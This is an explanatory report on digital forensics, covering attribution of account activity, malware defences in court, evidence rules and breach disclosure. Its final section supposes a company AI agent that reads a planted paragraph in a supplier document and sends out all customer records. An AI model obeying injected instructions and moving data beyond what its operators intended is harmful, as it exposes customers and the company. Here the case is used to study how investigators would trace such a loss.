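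The examiner should also save the prompt, the data supplied, the model's version and its full answer, since a second run may give a different answer.

Catalogs of known weaknesses can help with this checking. SOLVE-IT, an open project that Casey presents in his lecture, lists hundreds of forensic techniques, how each can fail, and what to do about those failures. For example, if a browser history lacks an entry the examiner expected, the catalog lists failure to recover the history from live data as a possible cause. Casey also shows a language model, connected to the catalog, that examiners can ask which weaknesses apply.

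Tracing a model's citations catches what it has invented or overstated, but not what it has left out. If the fictional company's team forgot to supply the Microsoft 365 log, every entry the model cited could be correct and its narrative would still omit the customer contract. The examiner therefore has to run some searches independently, starting by searching for the stolen account's name in every source the team collected.

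## From user account to person

The employee's account name appears throughout the invented company's timeline. Before the company dismisses or clears the employee, it needs to know who was using the account, and establishing that takes several inferences.

### The attribution chain

Attribution means linking an action to the account, program, person or organization behind it. An examiner can treat it as a chain from the action to a process, a logon session, an account, a credential, a device and finally a person.

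| Link | Supporting artifact | Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action to process | An audit record that names the process behind a file change | The process was running its own code | An attacker had injected other code into it |
| Process to logon session | The session number in the record of the program's start | Whoever opened the session started the program | Malware started it in the background |
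| Logon session to account | The login record with the same session number | The account's holder opened the session and kept control of it | Someone copied the token that keeps the session open |
| Account to credential | A record of the password, key or phone code that the system accepted | The log shows every way into the account | A program holds a second key that nobody remembers |
| Credential to device | The source address, and traces of the login on the device itself | Only one device had that address at the time | The traffic came through a relay or a neighbor's Wi-Fi |
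| Device to person | Door records, camera footage, witnesses, personal activity on the device | Nobody else was using or controlling the device | Other people share the device, or malware controls it |

Uncertainty accumulates along the chain. An examiner who is 95% sure of each of the six links, given the links before it, should be only about 74% sure of all six (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). Independent evidence, such as a camera recording of someone at the keyboard, can identify the person in another way.

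Linking a user account to a person depends heavily on evidence from outside the computer. In *The Trojan horse defence*, Šepec recommends using physical evidence, witnesses, motive and the accused's knowledge of computers.

Investigators can be especially tempted to stop at an internet address, before they have identified the person who used it. *Technical Soddi Defenses* (Steel, 2014), a review of US cases in which the accused blamed someone else, describes how a man named Ardolf broke the weak encryption on his neighbors' Wi-Fi and sent threats to Vice President Joe Biden in their name. In another case, a SWAT team raided a woman's home over online threats that a neighbor had posted through her unsecured router.

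Record and film companies also had trouble identifying the person responsible when they sued people whose internet connections had shared copyrighted files. One court compared an internet subscriber to someone who pays a telephone bill but did not necessarily make a particular call. Steel found that blaming someone else worked much better for defendants in these civil suits than in criminal trials, even though civil suits require less proof. This was partly because the companies could not seize and examine the defendants' devices.

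### Where the chain ends in the invented intrusion

In the invented intrusion, the timeline already links the archive to session 5B07 and the employee's account. Suppose the remote-access device had accepted the employee's password without requiring a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

The outside address behind the login belongs to a company that rents out servers, so for now the login can be traced only to a rented server. The company may know who paid, but it will probably require a court order to disclose the name, and the customer may have given a false one.

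The employee could have rented that server, so the examiner tests this explanation too. The employee's laptop was asleep from 18:10 until the next morning, so it wasn't the device used, but the employee could have used another one. The imitation login page could explain how a stranger got the password. An employee who wanted the records could have copied them during working hours without renting a server, but one who wanted to blame an outsider might have rented one.

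The evidence favors an outsider but doesn't identify one. The report should therefore say that someone logged in with the employee's password, not that the employee copied the files.

### Shared passwords, stolen tokens and service accounts

If session 5B07 had belonged to an administrator account whose password four people knew, the logs would fit all four equally well. The examiner would have to look at which device was used. A logon from one administrator's own workstation, ten minutes after that person had unlocked it with a fingerprint, would point fairly strongly to them. But many companies make administrators connect through one intermediate server. The file server would then record that server's address for all of them, and the examiner would need the intermediate server's log.

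Witnesses can help, but their statements also need checking. Steel describes a case in which a man wrote a letter taking responsibility for illegal downloads on his roommate's computer. He later admitted that the confession was false and that the roommate, who had helped him when he was homeless, had told him roughly what to write.

A stolen session token can break the link between an account and a person after a genuine login. When someone logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a token, a piece of data that the browser sends with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Anyone who copies the token can often continue the session without the password or the phone code. The login record then correctly shows that the employee logged in, but someone else made the later requests.

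The examiner can look for a single session used from two distant addresses or two different browsers. A change of address alone is weak evidence, because a laptop's address also changes when it moves from office Wi-Fi to a phone connection. In the invented case, the examiner should check whether Microsoft 365 recorded a new login before the attacker opened the customer contract. If it didn't, the attacker may have been using a token, and the company needs to revoke the account's open sessions as well as change the password.

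Some accounts have no single human user. A service account, for example, is one that programs use to log in to other systems. Service accounts and API keys (roughly, passwords for programs) are examples of non-human identities, which are credentials that software uses. Suppose the company's website, backup program and nightly report all use one service account, and a database records that this account exported the customer table at 02:10.

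All three programs use the service account, so the examiner compares the export with each program's log and the machine it runs on. If the times and addresses match the nightly report, the examiner then looks for who wrote or last changed the report's code, which the version history may show. The examiner also has to consider whether someone stole the password, because it is probably in three configuration files, and anyone who can read one can log in as the service account.

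### The defense that malware did it

Defendants sometimes accept that the activity came from their computer but blame malware for it. Aaron Caffrey, a British teenager, stood trial in 2003 over an attack that had severely slowed the Port of Houston's web systems in September 2001. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it was the UK's first jury trial under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

Both sides agreed that the attack came from Caffrey's computer. The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003) reports that examiners found attack tools on it but no trace of a trojan. Caffrey argued that a trojan could have erased itself, while the prosecution presented expert evidence that no such technology existed. The jury acquitted him after three hours.

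The verdict establishes only that the jury could not rule out a trojan. The missing traces counted against Caffrey only to the extent that a trojan would have left some, which was the point in dispute. His argument is easier to believe today because some malware runs only in memory and leaves little on the disk. Richard, Case and colleagues (2021), in *Digital investigation and the trojan defense, revisited*, suggest examining memory as one way to test such claims.

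Steel criticizes defense reports that conclude malware downloaded the illegal files just because it was on the computer and could in theory have done so. The examiner should run the malware under observation or analyze its code to find out whether it could have done what the defendant is accused of. If the malware gives an outsider full remote control, the defense should also show that it was active at the time and that the activity doesn't fit what the defendant was otherwise doing.

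In one Arizona case, the malware explanation failed this test because the malware arrived after the offense and could not have downloaded the images covertly. Steel found no published US case from 2004 to 2014 in which blaming malware or an unknown person led to an acquittal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because acquittals seldom produce a published opinion.

The evidence has sometimes supported the defense. Julie Amero, a substitute teacher in Connecticut, was convicted after her class saw pornographic pop-ups on a school computer. Independent experts later found advertising malware on it, and the pages had loaded in such quick succession that software had probably opened them. A court set aside the conviction in 2007, and Amero eventually pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct.

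In Turkey, police found incriminating documents on a computer belonging to Barış Pehlivan, a journalist at the news site Odatv. One file had a creation date of July 26, 2010. Arsenal Consulting, a US forensics firm, compared it with file-system records whose numbers increase with every change, regardless of the clock setting. These placed the file's creation and immediate deletion on the evening of February 11, 2011, three days before a police raid. Zero Day's *Hacking Team Customer in Turkey Was Arrested for Spying on Police Colleagues* explains that someone with physical access had planted the documents, along with spyware. The case therefore supports a defense that another person was responsible more directly than one that blames malware. Pehlivan and his colleagues were acquitted in 2017.

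Arsenal's findings about Rona Wilson, an Indian activist, point to malware. Wilson's lawyers asked the firm to examine a copy of his computer, on which police had found letters allegedly linking him to a banned Maoist group. Scroll.in describes how Arsenal reconstructed which program had started which. On January 11, 2018, a remote-control program called NetWire started after a login at 5:04 p.m. Within eight minutes, an attacker had used it to open a command window and unpack files into a hidden folder, including a document that investigators later cited. The attacker also mistyped a command and corrected it.

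This is strong evidence because it connects the malware to the particular files, and other examiners with the same copy can check it. But India's National Investigation Agency rejects it and says a government laboratory found no such malware. Joshi reports in *Bhima Koregaon* that the wider case was still in court in August 2026.

*R v F (2025)* (Ali, 2025) describes an English case in which the evidence refuted the defense. A man accused of having child sexual abuse images on an iPhone and an Android phone claimed that someone had hacked him. Ali, an expert witness, began by examining the man's claims. The defendant had received warnings about leaked passwords, but one of the apps holding the material required control of a phone number, so a password alone would not have been enough. Hacking both phones would also have required rare and very expensive flaws in two different operating systems.

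Ali then searched copies of both phones for malware. The only warning signs were the defendant's visits to websites about security and monitoring tools. Such a search can miss malware that leaves no files, and Ali had no memory capture from the time. The more persuasive finding was that the defendant had asked to join a Telegram group and the app had automatically downloaded what the group's members shared, which explained how the images had arrived.

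At trial in late 2025, the defendant accepted that nobody had hacked him and said instead that friends had used his phones while he was intoxicated. The prosecutor replied that he had asked for images over Christmas, when he would have been at home. The jury convicted him on every count. Refuting the malware explanation had not shown who was using the phones, so the prosecution had to prove that separately.

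Ali also describes a 2026 case, *R v M*, in which the police's own software wrongly identified a defendant as the creator of several WhatsApp groups. A second program and a check of the underlying databases showed that he had created none of them, and both sides accepted the correction.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, someone stole data from hundreds of companies without logging in to a human user's account at any of them. The companies had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use another service without a person's password.

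In Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) place the thefts between August 8 and 18. The attacker first counted each company's accounts, users and support cases, then exported the records and searched them for passwords and keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

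For an affected company, the chain would have looked like this:

| Step | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Action | Logged queries, such as one that counted all support cases |
| Process | A name such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which the requesting program supplies and can fake |
| Session and account | The "Drift connection user" |
| Credential | An OAuth token issued for Drift |
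| Device | Internet addresses, mostly belonging to relays |
| Person | Unknown |

The attacker deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived. Of the 20 internet addresses that Google published, 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the other two belonged to cloud providers. Interviewing employees about their whereabouts or passwords would not have helped much. The Drift account was supposed to read Salesforce data, so investigators could not tell theft from normal use by the account name alone. They had to look for unfamiliar program names, addresses and queries.

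Cloudflare's response also focused on software credentials. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that Cloudflare disabled the Drift user account and revoked its secrets. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, although it saw no sign of misuse.

A human account may still have been involved earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code storage service, between March and June 2025. The attacker added a guest user there, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

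Google called the attacker UNC6395 and Cloudflare called it GRUB1, according to SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign*. These labels let investigators group related activity, but they don't identify a person. Although Drift is an AI product, Google's report describes an outsider using Drift's tokens and does not suggest that the chat agent chose to take anything.

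### What the chain presupposes

The Drift investigators could treat the program that ran the queries as a tool and look for whoever was using it. The attribution chain depends on the assumption that software does what its code or its operator specifies, so an investigator looks for a responsible person at the end of the chain. A scheduled job may run unattended, but someone scheduled it. Malware may act against a computer's owner, but it follows its author's code or its operator's commands. Even when a bug produces a result nobody wanted, an examiner can look for the cause in the code and the people who wrote or used it.

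The same assumption shaped the verdict in *R v F*. Ali had concluded that the defendant intentionally copied some of the images, but that Telegram had downloaded most automatically. When the jury asked about intent, the judge told them they had to be sure the defendant had meant to download at least one image in each category. Nobody had to ask why Telegram downloaded the rest, because the app was following a fixed rule. An AI agent that chooses its own actions is harder to fit to this assumption.

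## What courts, regulators and opposing lawyers require

Suppose investigators trace the rented server in the invented intrusion to a suspect, and prosecutors bring charges in a US federal court. The suspect's lawyer can challenge every entry in the timeline. The judge decides whether each entry is admissible, meaning whether the jury may consider it, and the jury decides how much weight it deserves. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern the judge's decision, and many states have similar rules.

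### Relevance

Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Any likelihood ratio other than 1 is enough. Entry 11, in which the firewall recorded 2.19 GB leaving the file server, easily meets this standard even though it doesn't identify the file.

A judge may exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its probative value. For example, the defense would probably object to evidence that a suspect's laptop contained hacking tools that played no part in the intrusion.

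### Authentication

The prosecution also has to show that each item is what the prosecution says it is. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a jury to find the item genuine. For the login in entry 3, an administrator could testify that the log came from the company's remote-access device. Alternatively, under Rule 901(b)(9), the prosecution could present evidence that describes a system and shows that it produces an accurate result.

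Since 2017, a party has been able to use a qualified person's written certificate in place of the live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the firewall log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, such as the image of the file server, and its certificate usually relies on matching hashes. The party must give the other side notice and a fair chance to object. Courts generally treat a gap in the custody record as a matter of weight, so a gap is more likely to weaken the image as evidence than to keep it out.

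A certificate doesn't establish that the content is reliable. The official note to Rule 902(13), quoted in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), leaves the other side free to object "that the information produced is unreliable". Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules. The invented firewall's timestamps are an hour ahead of UTC, and the log is authentic even if someone converts them incorrectly.

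The low bar may suit server logs better than recordings, which almost anyone can now fabricate. Suppose the prosecution had a voice message in which the suspect seemed to offer the customer records for sale. Under a working draft of a new Rule 901(c), a defense that called the message a deepfake would first need enough evidence to support a finding that someone had fabricated it with generative AI. The prosecution would then have to show that the message was more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges reported dealing with deepfake issues.

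### Hearsay and business records

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove its content is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so a record a machine produces on its own is usually not hearsay.

A federal appeals court applied the definition of hearsay in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), in which the defendant said agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The prosecution used a Google Earth image with a marker at the agents' GPS coordinates. The court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed and labeled it automatically. If a person had placed and labeled it by hand, it would have been that person's assertion.

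The firewall's record of the connection in entries 10 and 11 is the same kind of evidence. The evidence linking the account in entry 3 to a named employee is different, because somebody in the personnel department typed that name into a directory. The ticket is also different, because the administrator wrote in it on Wednesday morning that nobody had a reason to run an archive program on the file server.

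Rule 803(6), the business records exception, may allow both into evidence. It covers a record that someone with knowledge made at or near the time of the event, if the company kept it in the course of regular business and made such records as a regular practice. The other side can defeat the exception by showing that the source or the circumstances are untrustworthy.

A DFIR team's report is unlikely to qualify for the business records exception if the team wrote it for a lawsuit. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railroad's accident report as an ordinary business record because it was used mainly for litigation rather than for running trains. The examiner should therefore expect to testify in person.

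A criminal defendant also has a constitutional right to confront witnesses. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert who tells the jury what an absent analyst stated can violate this right, even if the expert does so to explain their own opinion. Furman reports that lower courts are split on whether an expert may even rely on such a statement, and that most seem to say no.

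This could matter a great deal if the examiner who captured the file server's memory at 9:40 had left the company before the trial. A colleague could recompute the disk image's hash and repeat the analysis, but nobody could repeat the memory capture, and the absent examiner's notes might be the only account of how it was done.

### Expert opinion

A witness may generally describe what they saw, but explaining what an NTFS timestamp means requires an expert. Under Rule 702, the expert must be qualified and the testimony must help the jury. The testimony must also rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, and the opinion must reliably apply those methods to the case.

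A 2023 amendment added the standard of proof to the rule's text. The party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Many courts had been leaving the requirements to the jury, as questions of how much weight to give the testimony.

To judge reliability, federal courts often use five factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Suppose the examiner's opinion is that the archive's created time in entry 8 is genuine:

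- Testing: the examiner can create archives on a machine with the same version of Windows and check what happens to the timestamps.
- Peer review: researchers have published studies of how ordinary file operations and forgery tools change NTFS times.
- Error rate: no single figure exists, and NIST advises against one for software faults, so the examiner should describe the conditions under which the method fails.
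- Standards: the examiner can point to SWGDE's practices and the laboratory's written procedure, and should explain any departure from them.
- General acceptance: most practitioners use timeline analysis regularly, although this shows that they trust it more than that it is accurate.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to technical experts and allowed judges to choose the factors that fit the case. A judge might accept an examiner's opinion about the timestamp but reject the same examiner's opinion that the suspect was at the keyboard, because the timestamps provide no method for determining who was there.

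The official note to the 2023 amendment also warns forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty, or a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", when their method is subjective and could be wrong.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 may not cover a machine's conclusions when no expert presents them. Suppose an AI program analyzes the invented timeline and labels session 5B07 as data theft with 92% confidence. If an expert relies on the label, the judge can examine the program's reliability under Rule 702. If a technician who only ran the program presents the printout, it isn't clear that the rule applies, even though the same conclusion from a person would be expert testimony.

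The committee published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert. Most commenters thought the term was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That wording would help a DFIR team because it separates a firewall's record of a connection from a program's conclusion about it.

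Some commenters saw no problem yet for the rule to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought courts already faced one, especially in criminal cases. Other commenters feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Roth replied that the existing rules already allow parties to do so.

In May 2026, the committee revised the draft but did not advance it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A party offering evidence from such a system would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, unless the party had other convincing proof, such as validation tests with a low error rate. The party would also have to give notice before trial.

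The accompanying note lists what a judge would usually consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party hasn't shown that it's reliable. Validation studies could still show reliability, which might help a team that had tested its language model on timelines with known answers.

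The revised draft would need a new round of public comment, and the committee planned to consult technology experts at its fall meeting first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a DFIR team that wants to use an AI program's conclusion in court should bring an expert who can defend it.

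The committee has also considered the older Rule 901(b)(9), whose phrase "produces an accurate result" mixes authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a 2025 memo that warned against abolishing the rule outright because doing so could have unintended consequences for authenticating simple machine records.

### England and the Horizon convictions

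Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (UK government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 took the opposite approach, requiring the prosecution to show that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, and the presumption took its place. Parliament had already removed the equivalent requirement in civil cases in 1995, but without introducing a presumption (Mayer Brown, 2025).

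The presumption helped to produce one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local post offices, had to use accounting software called Horizon. It reported shortfalls that did not exist, and prosecutors treated them as theft or fraud. Mayer Brown cites reports of more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. So large a rise after Horizon's introduction was a reason to examine the software, even though a new system might also have caught more dishonest people.

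The subpostmasters could not easily rebut the presumption. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes how the Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, withheld the information about faults that they needed. A group of subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued, and in 2019 the High Court found Horizon unreliable. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament in 2024 quashed most of the rest.

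The government maintains that the main cause was the failure to examine and disclose evidence. According to DIGIT, it argues that changing the presumption could not protect defendants from a party that misleads the court. That is true, but a prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked would have had to call someone who could be asked about its faults. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how people can challenge a computer's output without proper access to the system (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

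In the invented case, an English prosecutor could rely on the presumption for the file server's audit log. The defense might argue that the missing record of when session 5B07 ended is a sign that the log was faulty. The defense's expert would need access to the server or a complete image of it to find out whether other records were missing.

Reform has been slow. The government ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025. According to Parallel Parliament, members of the Lords proposed restoring section 69 in February 2026. The next month they proposed a milder scheme that would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems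 to meet formal test protocols. Parallel Parliament shows that the proposers withdrew the scheme after the minister indicated a preference for changing court procedure.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case that uses a computer's output, that the computer worked. They approved narrower changes for ministers to discuss with the Lords. According to the committee's agenda, these would encourage compliance with existing conditions for admissibility. Under one such condition, in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a party using machine output that depends on information from a person must prove that the information was accurate.

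The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, did not include the changes or amend the part on hearsay, and the presumption remained in place.

Restoring section 69 might not be enough either. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, calls both the section and the presumption outdated because courts now see the output of systems that estimate probabilities. Such a system can work as designed and still give the wrong answer about a particular person.

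### Evidence from another EU country

The European Union leaves admissibility mainly to its member states. Its Court of Justice confirmed this in 2024 in a case about messages that French police had taken from EncroChat, an encrypted phone service. But the court also held that a criminal court must disregard evidence if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings.

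EU Regulation 2023/1543, which has applied since August 18, 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to preserve or produce data for a criminal case. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Subscriber details are easier to get than the content of messages, which requires a judge's approval and a sufficiently serious offense.

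If the server in the invented intrusion belonged to a hosting company in another EU country, a prosecutor could use such an order to ask who had rented it. The victim company cannot issue one, so it may have to involve the police before the hosting company deletes its records. National law would determine whether the court could use the answer as evidence.

### A report that survives cross-examination

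An expert's report has to let the opposing side check the work. US federal procedure requires experts to disclose their opinions and the basis for them. English criminal courts also require an expert to summarize the range of opinion where experts might differ. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* record its agreement that it would help if reports stated what regulation, if any, applied to the expert, but the committee postponed a final decision.

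For the invented intrusion, a defensible report could have these parts:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Each item examined, where it came from and its hash | The image of the file server and 90 days of firewall logs |
| Methods | Tools and their versions, tests, and corrections to the data | The subtraction of one hour from the firewall's times |
| Findings | What the records contain, with a reference for each | The firewall recorded 2.19 GB leaving the server |
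| Opinions | Inferences, their strength, and the alternatives | The transfer probably included the archive |
| Gaps | Missing records and what they could have shown | No record of when session 5B07 ended |
| Limits | Questions that the evidence cannot answer | Who was using the employee's account |

The separation between findings and opinions matters most, because a mistake in an opinion then leaves the findings intact. Consider this sentence from a first draft:

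> At 23:58 on Tuesday, the employee stole our customer records and uploaded them to a server abroad.

A cross-examiner would ask how the examiner knew that the employee was at the keyboard, and where the firewall log mentions customer records. "Stole" is a legal conclusion, and the registration of an internet address doesn't reliably show which country the machine is in. A safer version would be:

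> A program running under the employee's account created a 2.14 GB archive on the file server at 23:52:08 UTC on Tuesday. The server later transferred 2.19 GB to an outside computer, and in my opinion that transfer probably included the archive.

The new sentence is longer and less satisfying, but the examiner can support each part of it. If the lawyer asks about "probably", the examiner can cite the timing and the size, explain why the backup hypothesis failed, and concede that the attacker might have sent other files of about the same total size.

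### Deadlines that come before the answers

Regulators often require a statement while the team is still collecting evidence. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that controls personal data must notify the data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. No notice is required if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. European regulators consider an organization aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the period to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches.

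Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2023 rules, a listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The US attorney general can allow a postponement if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

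Suppose both sets of rules apply to the invented company. The administrator notices the archive program on Wednesday morning, and at 15:00 the examiner finds that it read customer records. The 72 hours would then end at about 15:00 on Saturday, several days before the team images the employee's laptop. If the directors decide on the following Monday that the incident is material, the SEC filing is due by that Friday.

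Both regimes allow for incomplete knowledge. The GDPR lets an organization supply information in phases, and the SEC requires an amended filing when missing details become available. The first notice could state that someone used an employee's account to open customer records, and that the company doesn't yet know how many customers the incident affects. Claiming on Saturday that there was "no evidence of theft" would be risky, because the firewall log already contains some. Opposing lawyers will compare the first notice with the final report, and a company that kept a dated record of what it knew at each stage can explain the differences.

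### Who gets to read the report

A company may want its investigators to write frankly without having to give their criticism to the people suing it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege can protect confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine can protect documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a company cannot keep a firewall log from the other side merely by sending it to a lawyer.

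Capital One, a US bank, tested these limits after an intruder took data on about 100 million people in the United States in 2019. The bank already had an incident response contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, its outside lawyers signed an agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services, but with the report going to the lawyers. Customers who sued the bank asked for the report.

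In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on its data breach, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. The bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. It had paid Mandiant's retainer from a budget for business-critical expenses and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

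Target, a US retailer, did better in 2015, when a court let it withhold most of the disputed documents from an investigation run to help its lawyers after a theft of payment card data. Target had run a separate, ordinary investigation alongside it. The invented company could do the same, with one team restoring the file server and explaining the incident to managers while another advises the lawyers. This costs more, and the protection depends on the teams doing different work. Even with two teams, an examiner should write every report assuming the other side may read it.

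### Storm-0558: a correction six months late

In June 2023, the US State Department noticed unusual access to its email in a detailed log that it had paid Microsoft extra for. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China had been reading mailboxes at the department and other organizations. The group forged login tokens with a stolen signing key, the secret value Microsoft uses to mark tokens as genuine. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for government and company mailboxes too.

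Microsoft had to explain how the attackers got the key. On September 6, 2023, it published *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*. According to the report, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory (a crash dump). A software fault left the key in the dump, and staff moved the file to a less protected network for debugging. The attackers later took over an engineer's account that had access to that network.

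Microsoft acknowledged that it had not kept its logs long enough to have a record of the theft, and called theft of the key from a crash dump the "most probable mechanism". But it presented the key's presence in the crash dump as a finding, even though it had not found a crash dump that contained the key.

On March 12, 2024, Microsoft added a correction acknowledging this. Its leading hypothesis was now the more general one that operational errors had let the key leave the secure environment and that the attackers had reached it through the engineer's account.

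The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* three weeks later. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also criticized Microsoft's delay in correcting the September account. Microsoft had told the board in November 2023 that the account was inaccurate, but left it unchanged for four more months, until the board had repeatedly asked about a correction.

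Microsoft's investigators had considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. A defensible account in September would have presented the crash dump explanation as an opinion and listed the missing file and expired logs as gaps in the evidence. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key.

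## Why the method assumes servers and human users

In almost every case so far, investigators were looking for a person who had used a computer, stolen a credential or written a malicious program. The invented company could lose the same customer records without anyone breaking in.

### The same loss with an authorized agent

Suppose the company has given its sales staff an AI agent. The agent runs on its own small server and uses a model hosted by an outside provider. It has permission to read the customer folder, run programs on the file server and send files to business partners. Every evening it sorts the day's new documents and deals with any requests in them.

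On Tuesday at 16:04, an employee receives a document from someone posing as a supplier and saves it with the other documents. One paragraph contains an address and a request to send a copy of all customer records there for an audit. That night the agent treats the paragraph as an instruction from the company, packs the records into a 2.14 GB archive and sends them. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

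The file server and the firewall record much the same times and sizes as in the original intrusion, but the investigation goes differently.

| Step | With the stolen password | With the misled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice something wrong | An archive program ran where nobody had a reason to use one | The agent packs files most evenings, so the entry looks normal |
| Copy the evidence | The examiner images the file server | The examiner images both servers, but the model runs on the provider's machines |
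| Date and measure the loss | The Master File Table and the firewall log give times and sizes | Unchanged |
| Work backward from the archive | The session leads to a remote login | The session leads to a service account on the agent's own server |
| Find the way in | The login came from an unfamiliar address | There is no such login |
| Look for other losses | The examiner searches for one employee's account | The examiner searches for a service account, an OAuth token and an API key |
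| Find the cause | Someone had the employee's password | The agent read 43 documents before it made the archive |
| Name who was responsible | Whoever used the password | An outsider wrote the paragraph, an employee saved it, and the agent acted on it |

The search for a cause takes longer here but can still succeed. The examiner can read all 43 documents, find the odd paragraph and compare the address in it with the one in the firewall log, and a match would be strong evidence. If the agent had read the paragraph on a web page that has since changed, there might be nothing to compare. Even with a match, the examiner would not know what other instructions or information the agent had used. An employee might have told it to grant every supplier's request by midnight, and the file server would have no record of that.

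It is also less obvious that this is an incident. Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, without mentioning who caused it, but their examples of incidents all involve an attacker. The invented loss still qualifies as an incident because the outsider had no lawful authority to obtain the records. If the agent had merely misunderstood a genuine supplier, the company would probably have to point to a policy the agent violated, and it may never have written one.

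### Forensic debt

*Forensic Debt*, a 2026 essay by an incident responder with about ten years' experience, names this problem in its title and defines it as the gap between what an organization's agents can do and what the organization could prove they did. The debt grows whenever someone gives an agent a new tool or permission without adding a way to investigate its use.

In March, the agent at the invented company could only read files. It gained permission to run programs in May and to send files to partners in August. Each change saved the sales staff some work, but nobody began recording what the agent read or which tools it used.

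Better prevention does not reduce the debt. The essay compares prevention to a lock on a door and investigation to a camera in the hallway. It also cites the software security group OWASP, whose list of ten ways agents fail includes hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. Security teams read the list as things to prevent, but they may also one day have to investigate each of them, and the list gives no method for doing so.

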